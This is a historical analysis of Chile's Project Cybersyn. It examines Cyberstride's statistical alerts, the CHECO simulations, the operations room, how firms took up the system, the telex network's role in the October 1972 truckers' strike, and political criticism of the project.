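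The starting probabilities have little effect here. An engineer who believed blips were ten times as common as steps would still favour a step by 60 to 1 after the second reading. The assumed spread matters much more. If the engineers had set the normal standard deviation at 0.06 instead of 0.03, the probability that nothing had changed would have been 89 per cent after the first reading. A setting the manager had never seen could therefore determine whether he heard about the fall on the first day.

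The team had to tune these settings separately for each series, which was slow. In May 1972 they took a week to deal with eight series because computer time was short. By July the temporary version of the software was routinely handling 30 indices. The permanent version was due by the end of August, but its first printout is dated 11 November.

In a report of January 1972, Beer added that the software would discard all its data once it had extracted any signal, to avoid creating "a vast bureaucratic machine". For the time being, the team would keep the figures to compare them with the government's economic plan. If the team had later discarded the figures as Beer intended, nobody could have checked what the filter had missed.

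### How long a firm had to put things right

If a firm let its recovery period run out, the algedonic signal went to its sector committee in CORFO, such as the one for textiles. From there it could rise to one of the four branches that grouped the sectors, and in principle to the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if a plant's problem reached the minister, since every level of management in between would have failed.

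Suppose, for illustration, that firms send in 500 readings one day and the software flags 25 of them. Firms correct 20 of these faults within the recovery period, and the other five go up to the sector committees. With no recovery period, all 25 would go up at once, and the committees would be supervising managers from the start. If the period never ended, none would go up, and a firm could conceal a failure indefinitely. The telex network and the statistics are the same in all three cases, so the length of the recovery period largely determines how much autonomy a firm has.

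Beer wrote that the system "could become oppressive" at this point. As a safeguard, he wanted the engineers to agree on a recovery period for each index with the workers' committee concerned. He argued that people would readily accept automatic reports of their difficulties as long as they controlled the terms. The reports had to be automatic because some managers might be too cocksure, lazy or corrupt to ask for help.

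A sensible period depends on the fault. Workers in a shed with a snapped drive belt may need a day to fix it, while those who lack an imported bearing may know within an hour that they cannot fix the fault alone. The periods also add up. If the firm, the sector committee and the branch each had three days, a fault that none of them could correct would take nine days to get past the branch.

The higher levels needed regular information as well as alerts, but Beer did not want to send them raw figures. A minister, in his example, should not receive the daily output figures for a limestone crusher in Arica. Instead, each level would combine some of its indices into a package for the level above, so a committee could follow the textile sector without inspecting every shed.

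A combined figure can hide changes at individual mills. If one mill's productivity falls from 0.75 to 0.63 while that of another the same size rises from 0.75 to 0.87, their average stays the same. The design guarded against this by sending the first mill's own alert up separately if the mill failed to recover. Beer concedes that the team combined indices in a "rough-and-ready" way and that much remained to be done.

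On paper, the designers meant firms to learn of their problems first and have time to fix them. This is good evidence that they did not set out to run factories from Santiago, but it does not establish that firms ever got that chance in practice. Isaquino Benadof, who managed Cyberstride at ECOM, told Medina that his office sent its results to CORFO without notifying the interventors.

### CHECO and the missing data

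CHECO, short for Chilean Economy, was meant to simulate what would happen if the government changed its investment policy or ran out of foreign currency, which officials could not learn from individual plants' alerts. Ron Anderton, a British systems engineer, did most of the work in England. Mario Grandi's team in Chile checked his calculations and sent a young engineer to train with him. They wrote the model with DYNAMO, a simulation tool from Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

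Chile's national planning office already used input-output analysis, which records how much each industry buys from the others. Beer objected that it represented the structure of an economy poorly, when the government's whole aim was to change that structure. He also objected that it could not easily include chance events and that it was static, while Chile was changing fast. In a simulation, by contrast, officials could add a new feedback loop, such as a link between wages and imports, and watch its effects build up over several simulated years.

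The first trial runs took place in June 1972. By September, the team had an experimental model of national income, inflation and foreign exchange, and separate models of light industry and the car industry. The results were disappointing. According to Medina, the team had tested the simulator on national statistics and blamed the poor results on the delay in producing those statistics. Beer adds that the statistics were out of date by different amounts.

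Uneven delays can do more harm than a uniform one. If prices are rising by 3 per cent a month, a model that compares June's wages with the previous December's prices will overstate what those wages can buy by 19 per cent, even though both figures were correct when they were collected.

The team's explanation is plausible, and it was convenient because it turned a failed test into an argument for the rest of Cybersyn. But wrong equations would also have given poor results. Running CHECO on an earlier year, for which the statistics were by then complete, would have helped to separate the two causes. Beer's remedy was to feed CHECO the latest figures from Cyberstride and have it recalculate the next ten years every day. He later called this "a dream unfulfilled", so the most important test of the team's explanation never took place.

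The members of Grandi's team saw themselves as "learning the trade", and none of them was keen for anyone to rely on the simulations. Beer, the project's scientific director, used them despite the team's warnings because he wanted whatever indications he could get for his own work on wider economic problems. He wrote later that he had no reason to think these indications had misled him, but he does not report checking them against events.

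### The operations room

Alerts that lower levels had failed to resolve would reach the operations room. Bonsiepe's team made it ten metres across, with seven fibreglass chairs in a circle. Medina writes that they chose seven because an odd number of people cannot tie a vote, and because the psychologist George Miller had argued in 1956 that people can process about seven channels of information at once.

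Each chair in the room had ten buttons on its right armrest, in three rows, instead of a keyboard. To look up the weaving shed, an official pressed a button in the top row to bring up a menu on a large screen. The menu showed which buttons in the second row to press for the textile firms. Pressing them brought up a flow chart or a set of figures on one of three smaller screens. A red light on each chair showed when someone was using the system, and during that time no one else could change the slides.

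These screens showed slides, though they looked like televisions or computer displays. Fifteen projectors behind the wall held 80 slides each, or 1,200 in all, and a sixteenth projected the menus. Someone behind the wall looked after the projectors and spoke to the people in the room over an intercom.

That person also put up the alerts. A fault detected by Cyberstride appeared in the room as a strip of acrylic tape bearing the firm's name, the abnormal index and an arrow pointing up or down. The strip went on a green background for a firm-level problem, yellow for the sector and red for the branch, and a lamp beside it shone more brightly for more serious problems. If the person forgot to put up a strip, officials in the room could miss a fault that the software had correctly found. The firm-level alerts are also hard to reconcile with the recovery period. If they included problems that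 a firm still had time to correct, the officials would have known about them too soon.

The team had planned to finish the room by 9 October 1972, but it struggled to find a large enough space, and the British supplier of the projectors delivered late. By Beer's account, everything was in "experimental working order" on 10 January 1973. Allende had visited ten days earlier, on a summer day so hot that the electronics malfunctioned. Rodrigo Walker, one of the designers, recalled in an interview with Medina that pressing the button for one slide brought up another. Allende told the team to keep going. The designers had wanted the buttons to travel 20 millimetres when pressed, but they could not get the parts and settled for 3.

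Beer chose large buttons because he assumed that the men in the chairs would not know how to type, and he wanted no typist between them and the machine. Medina criticises the assumptions about gender behind this choice. Typing was usually a secretary's job, so the designers removed the one task that would normally have brought women into such a room. Beer also liked that people could thump the buttons to make a point, which Medina describes as a masculine form of expression.

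Part of this criticism has a good answer. Few factory workers could type either, and Beer intended the room as a prototype for others that workers' committees would use, so the buttons removed a barrier for a weaver. But the designers could have removed that barrier and still imagined a typist in one of the seven chairs. The buttons also did not remove the intermediary, since the officials still depended on a person behind the wall.

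Another criticism is that the buttons could call up slides but could not send an instruction to a factory after a discussion. Espejo concedes this weakness and links it to the haste of the project's last few months. He denies that it discredits the idea, and points to the decision rooms that companies in Europe and elsewhere built later. Those rooms are evidence that managers wanted the idea, but not that it improved their decisions.

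The telex network provides a stronger defence. Cybernet carried messages in both directions, and Roberto Cañete, who had interpreted for Beer and Allende, was in charge of both its communications centre and the construction of the room. Someone could therefore have taken a decision from the room to the centre and sent it to the factory within minutes. But the design had no way of following up the decision. The system would issue another alert if a firm failed to correct a fault in time, but not if it ignored an order from the room. The officials would have to work out from later readings whether anyone had carried out their decision.

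## Factory records and participants' accounts: who used the system and who trusted it

In a message to Congress on 21 May 1973, Allende gave official figures on Project Cybersyn's spread. By that month, Medina reports, 26.7 per cent of the nationalised firms had joined the system to some degree, and these firms earned half of the sector's revenue. The team had planned to have 30 firms online by August 1972, and by May 1973 it had more than a hundred.

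If about a quarter of the firms earned half the revenue, the average firm inside the system earned about 2.7 times as much as the average firm outside it. The team had evidently brought in many of the largest firms, a sensible way to cover a lot of production with few telex machines. But these firms are a poor guide to the rest, since a big mill could probably spare a clerk to compile daily figures more easily than a small workshop could.

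### What "connected" meant

A firm could be connected without anyone there using the system to make a decision. It might have a telex machine but seldom send figures. It might send figures every day, but its manager might never see the resulting reports, or might read them and carry on as before. "To some degree" covers all of these cases, and Allende's percentages do not distinguish between them.

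Managers also had a reason unrelated to Cyberstride's warnings to accept a telex machine. Roberto Cañete, who ran the communications centre, told Medina that the team sometimes promised free installation to win them over. Owners of private factories asked him whether they could join because they wanted a free telex. They presumably cared more about reaching suppliers than about having a state agency watch their output.

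Medina writes in her book that people did not associate the telex network, the project's best-known part, with Cybersyn as a whole. A manager could have used a telex machine every day to chase yarn deliveries without thinking of himself as a user of Cybersyn. That may be one reason Vicente Poblete, who managed the Yarur mill, remembered nothing of the computer system thirty years later.

The telex network was the only part of the project that Allende's government used regularly. According to Medina, the operations room never went into service, and Shalizi remarks in his notes on her book that it never mentions a decision maker consulting CHECO's models. After October 1972, CORFO set up an informatics directorate to connect more firms and to get the state to use more of Cybersyn's data in its operations. CORFO probably would not have assigned the second task if officials had already been relying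 on the data.

### Late figures and reluctant managers

Beer's early reports described a tool for controlling the economy in real time, but firms sent their figures only once a day. Isaquino Benadof, Cyberstride's manager at ECOM, told Medina in 2002 that the team had been greatly frustrated by having to remind managers to send their data.

Computer processing added to the delays. ECOM first gave the project time on its most powerful machine, an IBM 360/50. When processing delays there passed 48 hours, the team moved to a Burroughs 3500, which fewer people wanted to use. The queue for the machine seems to have mattered more than its speed. Espejo recalls that data and reports ran a few days late, which the team called "almost real time".

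Suppose a loom part breaks in a weaving shed on a Monday and every figure is held at the computer centre for two days. The software also needs a second low reading to distinguish a lasting fall from a temporary one.

| Day | In the weaving shed | At the computer centre |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Looms stop, and the firm sends a low figure | The figure waits |
| Tuesday | The looms are still idle, and the firm sends a second low figure | Both figures wait |
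| Wednesday | The looms are still idle | The software processes Monday's figure and cannot yet rule out a blip |
| Thursday | The looms are still idle | The software processes Tuesday's figure and reports a lasting fall |

A mill manager who has known about idle looms since Monday learns nothing from a report about them on Thursday, though he could still learn from a warning about a slow decline that nobody in the mill had noticed. An official in Santiago cannot see the looms, so Thursday's report may be his first news of the breakdown. Delay therefore made the reports lose more of their value for managers than for officials in Santiago, although managers had to make sure someone compiled the figures every day.

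Shalizi judges that the lag made Cyberstride a complete failure at catching problems early and gave frantic managers little reason to send figures promptly. Late figures would then have delayed the reports further, giving managers even less reason to bother, and the project had no good way to break this positive feedback loop. In her book, Medina notes that Espejo and Benadof had no authority to make firms adopt the system, and that managers "remained unconvinced that it warranted their total compliance".

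Officials at the centre did find a use for figures that were a few days old. After October 1972, CORFO staff turned the telex messages into a daily report, with charts, on production, transport and bottlenecks, which was hand-delivered to the presidential palace. Medina calls this a considerable advance on the old six-month wait for statistics. The reports continued until September 1973 and are the best evidence of steady use, but their readers were ministers and their staff rather than mill managers.

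A manager could believe every number Cyberstride produced and still ignore a report about something he had seen for himself days earlier, so distrust does not explain all of the managers' reluctance.

### Who heard about a fault first

Cyberstride was designed to send its first warning only to the interventor, and to alert CORFO only if the firm failed to correct the fault within its recovery period. But Benadof recalled that his office received the firms' figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results by telex to the control room in CORFO. By his account, it did not notify the interventors or follow Beer's steps for passing an alert upwards.

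This would have reversed the intended order of alerts. If the software had flagged 25 faults and firms could have corrected 20 of them in time, CORFO would still have heard about all 25 instead of only the remaining five. An interventor would have received the system's warning only if someone in CORFO chose to pass it on, so local correction would have depended on the central attention it was supposed to make unnecessary.

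The project's own telexes, which Medina found in the archive, give a third version. When an indicator left its accepted range, someone at ECOM alerted the firm, CORFO's telex room and Espejo "all at the same time". In this version the interventor got the warning, but no earlier than CORFO and Espejo did.

The telexes are stronger evidence than Benadof's account, because their senders wrote them at the time and he was speaking almost thirty years later. But he managed the office that sent the results, and the surviving telexes may not represent every firm or month. Staff may also have followed different routines in 1972 and 1973. According to both the telexes and Benadof, CORFO heard of faults without waiting for the recovery period to end, so the period could not serve the purpose Beer intended.

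An early alert at CORFO could affect a factory even if nobody at CORFO issued an order. If someone in Santiago telephoned about a fault the weavers were already repairing, they would have to answer for it before their time to fix it had run out. A manager who expected such calls would also have a motive to send bad figures late or make them look better. Shalizi observes that Medina's book does not discuss false reporting. He suspects that the possibility may not have occurred to anyone at the time, and that false reporting would have mattered if the system had become important.

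The telexes do not establish that officials used the early warnings to overrule managers. Medina suggests that the gap between design and practice may reflect how unfinished the project was. The team had meant to set up similar chains of management inside plants, firms and sector committees, but never did. CORFO's computing staff also had little power over the factories, as the daily reminders show. The firms had lost their guaranteed time to act alone, but it is unknown whether they had any less freedom in practice.

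The lost safeguard was a rule about whom to telephone and when, and nothing in the machinery enforced it. In a passage that Shalizi quotes, Medina points out that one member of CORFO's telex staff could have defeated it just by telling a colleague in a nearby office. Beer relied on such rules for much of the factories' protection, and a few busy people could stop following them without changing the software.

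### Workers and the factory models

CORFO's engineers had explicit instructions to build their models of each factory with its workers' committee. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile firms for the project, told Medina in 2003 that engineers often talked down to workers, or ignored them and dealt with the management.

The engineers also tended to leave out the politics and present the project as technology, to avoid labour disputes. That is understandable in factories where workers sometimes refused to listen to a manager from a rival party. But it left workers with little reason to care about the system, since the benefits it was meant to bring them were political. The team prepared courses to teach workers to use the new tools, and planned simple operations rooms for the factories, with blackboards instead of screens. The courses ended before they could produce results, and most workers never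 learned that Cybersyn existed.

Espejo, however, writes that engineers agreed the indicators with both managers and workers. As operations director he knew what the engineers were supposed to do, and in some factories they may well have done it. Kohn's account of what happened in the factories deserves more weight, because he worked on the models himself and had no obvious motive to make his colleagues look condescending. But his experience was in textiles, and engineers in other industries may have behaved better.

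The engineers' methods may themselves have favoured managers. In her book, Medina compares them with Taylorism, which breaks factory jobs into timed steps and gives management closer control of labour. Cybersyn's engineers also used time analysis, and she argues that they could have unintentionally built this kind of control into the computer model. For example, if an engineer timed the weavers, agreed the result only with their manager and entered it as the shed's capability, the software would measure their work against it every day, though they had no say in the figure.

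Members of the team disagreed about how much say workers should have. Herman Schwember, an engineer in the core group, published diagrams in a 1977 article that placed a worker at the centre of the nation's nested systems and inside both Systems 1 and 5 of Beer's model. He wrote that workers needed effective ways to respond at every level, but should also learn to accept and even demand expert advice. This would "avoid confusion in their roles", as Medina quotes him. Beer came to hold the opposite view, and urged in a report and in a letter to Allende that workers learn to build the models themselves instead of turning to experts.

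Beer's proposal would have dealt with Kohn's complaint directly, because the weavers would have made the model themselves. The team never tried the idea, and Medina doubts that it would have worked as Beer hoped. She cites a study of participation in Allende's Chile by Juan Espinosa and Andrew Zimbalist, who found that workers' representatives have usually grown apart from the people they represent and become privileged administrators. Handing Cybersyn to "the workers" would in practice have put a few of them in charge. Even so, a weaver on the committee would have known more about looms than a visiting engineer did.

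### What managers accepted

On 19 April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that nobody had accepted, or even understood, the project's final aim of a revolution in management. He had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and only a few members of the team seemed to grasp the concepts. Managers accepted Beer's work, he wrote, to the extent that it gave them tools for managing more effectively in the traditional way. He warned that this mixture of new tools and traditional management could increase bureaucracy if it was handled badly.

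Kohn is unlikely to have been flattering or misremembering, because he wrote this while the project was still running, to the man with the most reason to be disappointed by it. But this is one engineer's impression, and he does not say how many managers he had in mind. His remark about the team is also too harsh on its core members. According to Medina, they had formed a fourteen-person study group that read the information theorist Claude Shannon and the economist Herbert Simon and invited the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela to speak.

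Kohn's complaint in the letter was about whether managers accepted Beer's theory of how a firm should govern itself. Managers could reject that theory and still trust a figure enough to act on it, so the letter does not show that they thought the warnings were wrong. Those who welcomed better tools for their usual work had accepted part of the system, which may have been as much as anyone could reasonably ask in a year of shortages and runaway inflation. But it meant that factories would use Cyberstride's indicators to support whatever kind of management they already had.

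At Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, workers did use the figures. Its interventor, R. Beca, told Medina that the indicators motivated the employees, who cited them when they asked for bonuses. Workers also used the indicators to encourage one another to raise the factory's collective output rather than their individual results. They evidently trusted the numbers enough to bargain with them. But once pay depends on an indicator, workers have the same reason that managers already had to want it to look good.

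Beca was an unusual interventor, because he was also director of ECOM, the company that ran Cyberstride. When he left Mademsa, the factory stopped all its work on Cybersyn. He told Medina that use of the system depended heavily on the interventor's support. The workers' interest in their bonuses had not been enough to keep the work going, perhaps because they had no authority over the telex or the engineers' visits. One factory cannot establish a pattern, but because interventors were appointed by party quota, many other factories could have lost a sympathetic manager in the same way.

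### The dispute over the project's purpose

Beer and the engineers increasingly wanted different things from the project. In October 1972 Beer wrote that its aim was to transform all industrial management and bring Chilean industry to full capacity within a year. A few weeks later he told Espejo by telex that the complete idea was a hundred times bigger than Cybersyn. By December he had redrawn the scheme so that it ran from the Chilean people up to the Ministry of Economy, with Cybersyn supplying only one of its inputs. Medina writes that his colleagues often called him a genius, but that he also kept hearing his plans were politically unrealistic.

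Many of the engineers described their work as mainly technical. As they saw it, they were building a new tool for running an economy in chaos, and learning cybernetic theory could wait. Espejo argued for this view in a letter to Beer on 22 May 1973, the day after Allende's message to Congress. He thought ideological problems were secondary for the government in the short term. The team could make models that produced effective economic solutions, he wrote, and use these to dismantle the bureaucracy. Beer recalled in 2001 that Espejo's technocratic leanings had increasingly frustrated him during 1973.

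Beer's description of Espejo is not entirely fair. When Beer sent his Chilean colleagues a draft speech, Espejo objected that Beer was treating the revolution as a problem of control. In a telex that Medina quotes, Espejo replied, "There is for instance the problem of power," and warned that a cybernetics that ignored power might serve social repression. Espejo's later view, that Beer's model mattered more than the technology, is also close to what Beer had been telling him in 1973. Espejo may have changed his mind, or he may always have agreed with Beer about the goal and thought only that goods had to reach the shops first, as the words "in the short term" suggest.

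Eight days after Kohn's letter, Beer warned in a paper called *On Decybernation* that if the government took the invention apart and used only the pieces it liked, the tools could become instruments of oppression. The simultaneous alerts partly support his warning, because they gave CORFO the daily knowledge of factories that his design had made possible, without the delay meant to protect those factories.

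Beer's argument was also convenient. If Cybersyn could be judged only as a whole, no failure of a part could count against the design, because nobody had ever run the whole. His view of success required managers, workers, engineers and officials to change how they dealt with one another within about two years, with no power to make them do so. A plan that works only under those conditions is weak, even if each part is sound.

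The engineers' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different parts of the project. In November 1972, just after the telex network had helped the government through a national emergency, Schwember wrote to Beer that the team's real power and influence were growing beyond anything it had imagined. He was describing the team's standing with ministers. Kohn's gloomy letter, five months later, was about the factories, and the team could gain influence with the cabinet while managers there went on neglecting their daily telex.

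Fernando Flores, who had started the project and became economy minister, later doubted that better regulation could have solved his problems in the cabinet. "My problem was not variety," he told Medina, but "persuading other people". The team arguably had the same problem in the factories. It had software, telex machines and a theory, but depended on managers' goodwill for every figure.

### Whose accounts survive

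For her article on the project, Medina interviewed eleven people between 2001 and 2004, about thirty years after the events. They included Beer, Flores, Cañete, Benadof and Kohn. Beca is the only one she cites as a factory manager, and she cites none as a shop-floor worker. Our knowledge of how Mademsa's workers used their indicators therefore comes from Beca, their manager.

Nearly all the participants who contributed to the study said the project had changed their lives, and most went on to senior posts in universities or technology companies. People to whom the project had meant little would have been harder to find and less willing to talk. This probably makes the interviews too favourable. It also makes unfavourable testimony more credible, such as Benadof's account of the missing alerts, because he was criticising his own office.

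The surviving papers also document the project's centre more than its factories. Most of the letters and telexes that Medina cites come from Beer's collection in Liverpool, so they record what people chose to tell him or what he told them. Other papers survive because Espejo and a colleague carried copies out of CORFO's headquarters on the day of the coup. A mill's own file of warnings, with a manager's notes in the margin, would be more useful than any of these, but Medina cites none.

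There is also no count of the alerts that managers accepted or rejected. Researchers who study officials' reliance on algorithms today can plant errors in the advice and record who follows it, but the Chilean team was trying to get a system running and measured nothing like this. Even a count of accepted alerts would not have shown whether managers could tell real faults from false alarms. Suppose two managers each receive 100 alerts, of which 60 are about real faults, and each acts on 60. If one acts on exactly the 60 real faults and the other picks alerts at random, the second can expect to catch only 36 real faults, but both have accepted 60 per cent of the alerts. Someone would have to go back to the factory and check which faults were real to see the difference.

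## The October 1972 strike as an unplanned test

In October 1972 a strike by truck owners gave factory managers an urgent reason to use their telex machines. A manager had much more to gain from reporting that his fuel was about to run out than from sending in the day's output.

The dispute began in Aysén, a remote southern province where the government planned to set up a state transport service. Almost all members of the truckers' guild owned only one or two trucks, according to the anthology *Chile*, and they feared the competition. On 11 October they took their vehicles off the roads. Shopkeepers, bank employees, professional associations and some student and peasant organisations joined them, and the stoppage became national.

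Allende's supporters called the stoppage an employers' lockout, and his opponents called it a national strike. The truckers had their own grievance, but the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period records that several opposition groups had shared the aim of a long nationwide strike in September or October that would "produce a national crisis".

Factories were poorly placed to withstand the strike. In early September the manufacturers' association had reported that industry lacked raw materials and spare parts, according to a newspaper article reprinted in CEP's *Los mil días de Allende* (2022). The association opposed the government, but even the pro-government newspaper *Clarín* admitted that month that production and distribution had suffered.

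### A command centre in the palace

Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for the president, the cabinet, the leaders of the coalition's parties and representatives of the national labour federation. Mario Grandi, who led the CHECO team in Chile, put the number at about 35. Each of them could call on contacts in their own organisation to get things done. Flores described this network as "normal people" and said, "Forget technology." Medina thinks Flores had a point but oversimplified, because the arrangement combined people and machines.

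Flores also set up specialised centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines linked them to the palace, and a secret telephone network of 84 numbers connected some of the most important people in the government, the coalition and the labour federation. Cybersyn's telex room at CORFO became the centre for industry.

Staff there matched shortages with supplies and revised their plans as new reports came in. Suppose a dye works had fuel for two more days. Its interventor would telex the textile sector committee, where staff would check other messages for a firm with spare fuel, a free truck and a road that strikers had not blocked. They would then ask that firm to send the fuel. If the truck met a roadblock, someone would report it and the staff would look for another route. Espejo told Medina about such requests, including one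 for a truck to fetch raw materials from Valparaíso, and said that bureaucratic procedures would have made them harder to meet.

Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day during the strike, or about one every 43 seconds. Medina reports that twenty telex machines ran at once in the room at CORFO. Even if every message had passed through that room, each machine would have handled only about 100 a day. A team of people could read 2,000 messages a day, which is probably why the staff managed without software to filter them.

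Gustavo Silva, CORFO's executive secretary for energy, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against the effects of a strike by 40,000 truckers. If each striker kept one truck off the road, every loyal truck would have had to do the work of 200, which coordination could not achieve. Finding return loads for trucks that would otherwise have come back empty might have doubled what the 200 carried, but that would still have been only 1 per cent of the strikers' capacity. The larger benefit must have come from choosing what to carry first. The government also requisitioned vehicles during the strike, so Silva's 200 may not have been the whole fleet.

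### What the strike tested

The telex network and the people reading its messages did this work, with little help from the rest of Cybersyn. The temporary version of Cyberstride covered few indices, and Beer records that the permanent one produced its first printout six days after the strike ended. CHECO was still experimental, and the team did not complete the prototype operations room until late December.

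A finished Cyberstride would probably not have helped much either. It could have detected a fall in the dye works' output, but the interventor already knew about that. Its ratios would not have shown whether the works lacked fuel, dye or a driver, whereas he could explain the problem in a sentence by telex.

The strike tested whether officials would act on timely information when they had the authority to do so, and by the participants' accounts they did. The people in the palace could give orders and the firms wanted help, two conditions that had often been missing when the team asked for routine figures. Because no software recommended where to send the trucks, the strike did not test whether officials would notice bad advice from a computer.

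Silva also told Medina that a telex, unlike a telephone call, left a written record, which "lets you correct your mistakes and see why things happened". An official who had sent a truck down a blocked road could look up what he had known at the time.

### Whether the network saved the government

Medina writes that the telex network "helped the government survive". New Statesman's *New Times* goes further and describes the strike as "defeated" after 24 days in which Cybersyn supported the resistance to it.

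The strike's end looks more like a compromise. NZPA-Reuter's *Chilean strike not settled* reports that talks with the truckers' leader, León Vilarín, broke down on 1 November, when by his account the two sides were about to sign. Allende then brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. One of them, General Carlos Prats, became interior minister and settled the strike on 5 November after ten hours of negotiation. The government promised to drop legal action against the leaders, return the vehicles and businesses it had requisitioned and take no reprisals. According to The Press' *Chile’s costly strike over* (1972), observers found these terms almost identical to those Allende had offered two days into the strike.

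The network may have helped Allende hold out for those terms by keeping some goods moving for nearly four weeks. But the army was also enforcing a curfew, and a general had credibility with the strikers that a Socialist minister lacked. During the strike, the US State Department's contingency paper, *Paper Prepared for the Ad Hoc Interagency Working Group on Chile*, rated Allende's chances of surviving it as "better than even". It based this judgement on the military's respect for the constitution, and predicted that he would make concessions.

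Workers also kept the economy going by defending factories against attack, adapting machines to new tasks and setting up neighbourhood networks to distribute essential goods. Some together seized private firms that had stopped production. The telex network may have helped workers obtain materials, but it was not the reason they decided to keep working.

Because nobody can rerun October 1972 without the network, Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, used monthly data on 20 industrial sectors to model how far each sector's output should have fallen when trucking collapsed. The model assumes that some inputs can replace one another and that a sector needs others in fixed proportions. Total industrial output fell by roughly 9 per cent. Output in four sectors that the government had prioritised was an average of 17 index points higher than the model predicted.

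This is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that the government's efforts worked. If priority had made no difference, assigning the label to sectors at random would have produced a lead at least this large about one time in ten. Priority also brought more than telex messages. The protection was concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so the 17 points cannot isolate the network's contribution. In food and beverages, where the need for coordination was greatest, priority made no measurable difference. Edwards concludes that Cybersyn was better at protecting the sectors that were easiest to protect than those that most needed protection.

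Edwards's result for food seems to conflict with the report in The Press, which describes serious shortages in the cities of everything except essential food. Both may be right, because Edwards measured factory output, and trucks and neighbourhood networks could have kept existing stocks of essential food moving.

Most of the other figures come from people who ran the network. Flores and Beer both give a figure of 2,000 messages, but they worked closely together and may be repeating the same estimate. Beer also wrote that about 400 firms, covering around 70 per cent of the industrial economy, were using the system by about the time of the strike. Allende's official figures for the following May are much lower, perhaps because Beer counted every firm the telex network could reach. The network very probably helped some factories stay open, but the evidence does not show that it saved the government.

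### From emergency messages to a daily report

After the strike, CORFO compiled a daily report for the palace using data that was a few days old. These figures could show ministers a shortage while it was still growing. With the previous delay of six months, production figures for October 1972 would have reached them in April 1973, too late to respond to the strike.

The report was still too slow for directing trucks. A minister could learn from it that cement deliveries had been falling all week, but not which road was open that morning. For that, officials needed the original messages and a person to compare them.

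### The second strike

The truckers stopped work again on 26 July 1973 and stayed out until the coup on 11 September. Other guilds joined them, as they had in October. According to *Chile*, this strike caused the government much more serious problems than the first. Inflation over the previous 12 months had reached 323 per cent, and firms had not replaced the stocks they used up during the first strike. Prats persuaded his fellow commanders that they had a patriotic duty to help settle the dispute, and Allende brought the military back into the cabinet on 9 August, but this time the strike continued.

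More firms had joined Cybersyn since October, so a lack of connections is unlikely to explain why the second strike went differently. Officials could use the network to locate a truck and find an open road, but they could not use it to stop an attack on the truck or refill an empty warehouse. In Ashby's terms, they had good information about the disturbances but too few ways to respond. The second strike shows that a working network was not enough to end a national stoppage. Whether the government could have survived the first strike without the network is unknown.

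### The opposite lessons of Flores and Beer

The October strike raised the project's standing. Espejo recalled that ministers became "much more interested" in Cybersyn, and Flores believed that Allende made him economy minister because of his role during the emergency. According to a letter from Schwember that Medina quotes, Flores also hoped to win support by cultivating a myth around his scientific qualifications.

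In office, though, Flores came to expect less of technology. He still thought Cybersyn useful, but he did not believe even a finished version could deal with runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices, hoarding and the threat of violence. He spent less time on the project, and Beer complained in 1973 that their relationship had "collapsed almost completely".

Beer drew the opposite lesson, that cybernetics could do far more for Chilean socialism. In December he proposed extending it from production to distribution and consumption. He had only limited information about how workers had improvised during the strike, but what he knew excited him. He wanted to give them tools to build on their improvisation. In a lecture in February 1973 he said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power".

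Beer also urged the government to feature Cybersyn in its propaganda, as a symbol of Chile's technical skill under socialism. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) argues that people should remember the whole project as "a masterful branding effort". That fairly describes some of his plans, but not the use of the telex room to find fuel for factories.

Flores understood the government's position better than Beer did, because most of the problems Flores listed began outside the factories and could not be fixed from inside them. Beer was right that workers could organise production and distribution themselves. But they had done so in October without a cybernetic model of either, so their success was weak evidence that they needed one.

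### When emergency channels stay open

Allocating trucks centrally during the strike made sense because a mill manager in the south could not know that a truck was standing idle in Valparaíso, and two managers might have claimed the same truck. This fits Beer's rule that the upper levels should do only what the whole organisation needs. Workers needed no help from Santiago to adapt a machine to a new task, and they did it on the spot.

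The same channels also let the palace send orders down without going through the bureaucracy. This saved time, but it bypassed officials who might have noticed mistakes in the orders. The strike was the reason for skipping these checks, and it ended on 5 November, but some of the arrangements continued. Grandi said the secret telephone network stayed in use for the rest of Allende's presidency. On 8 September 1973, during the second strike, Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the palace.

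Another emergency measure during the October strike met more resistance. The government forced Chile's 155 radio stations to join the state network, saying it wanted to prevent alarmist reporting, and suspended 16 that disobeyed. The Press' *Allende breaks off strike talks* (1972) reports that an appeals court ruled the restrictions unconstitutional and that Allende then lifted them. Outsiders could challenge this measure much more easily than orders given over a secret telephone line, because anyone with a radio could hear what the government had done. Orders sent by telex at least left the written record that Silva valued, but someone outside the command centre would have needed access to that record and the authority to act on it.

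## The political record: opposition, the coup, and similar systems in the Soviet Union and Uruguay

In January 1973, two months after the truckers' strike ended, the Chilean weekly *Ercilla* ran an article on Project Cybersyn headlined "Mr Beer's 'Big Brother'", a reference to the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *1984*. The same year, the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* ran one headlined "Secret plan 'Cyberstride': Popular Unity controls us by computer". Medina places *Ercilla* in the political centre, so suspicion of the project went beyond the right.

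### What the critics got right

The headlines exaggerated what the computer held. Firms sent in totals for each factory, such as stocks, output and the number of workers absent. An official could not have used these to look up a citizen.

The charge still had some basis. Beer had included absenteeism as a measure of social unease, and an official who wanted to break a strike could have used it to see where workers were restless. The government had also done little to explain the project. Most workers had never heard of it, so talk of a "secret plan" was easy to believe.

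Beer's approach to publicity would have done little to reassure anyone who already feared the government. He wanted to combine the language of Marxism with that of modernisation, and he spoke of "the people's science". In public he credited Chilean scientists and left out his British colleagues. At his request the folk singer Ángel Parra wrote a "Litany for a Computer and a Baby About to Be Born", whose chorus called for stopping anyone who did not want the people to win. It would have been more reassuring to publish a list of the figures each factory sent and who could read them.

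Two British magazines, *New Scientist* and *Science for People*, also accused the system of being too centralised and of abusing Chileans. John Adams, writing in *Science for People*, mocked Beer's theory of freedom with the slogan "Liberty is Control", to go with Orwell's "War is Peace". Thomas quotes his argument that Chileans were fighting over who should control the country, and that Beer was giving one side a tool that would greatly strengthen its control.

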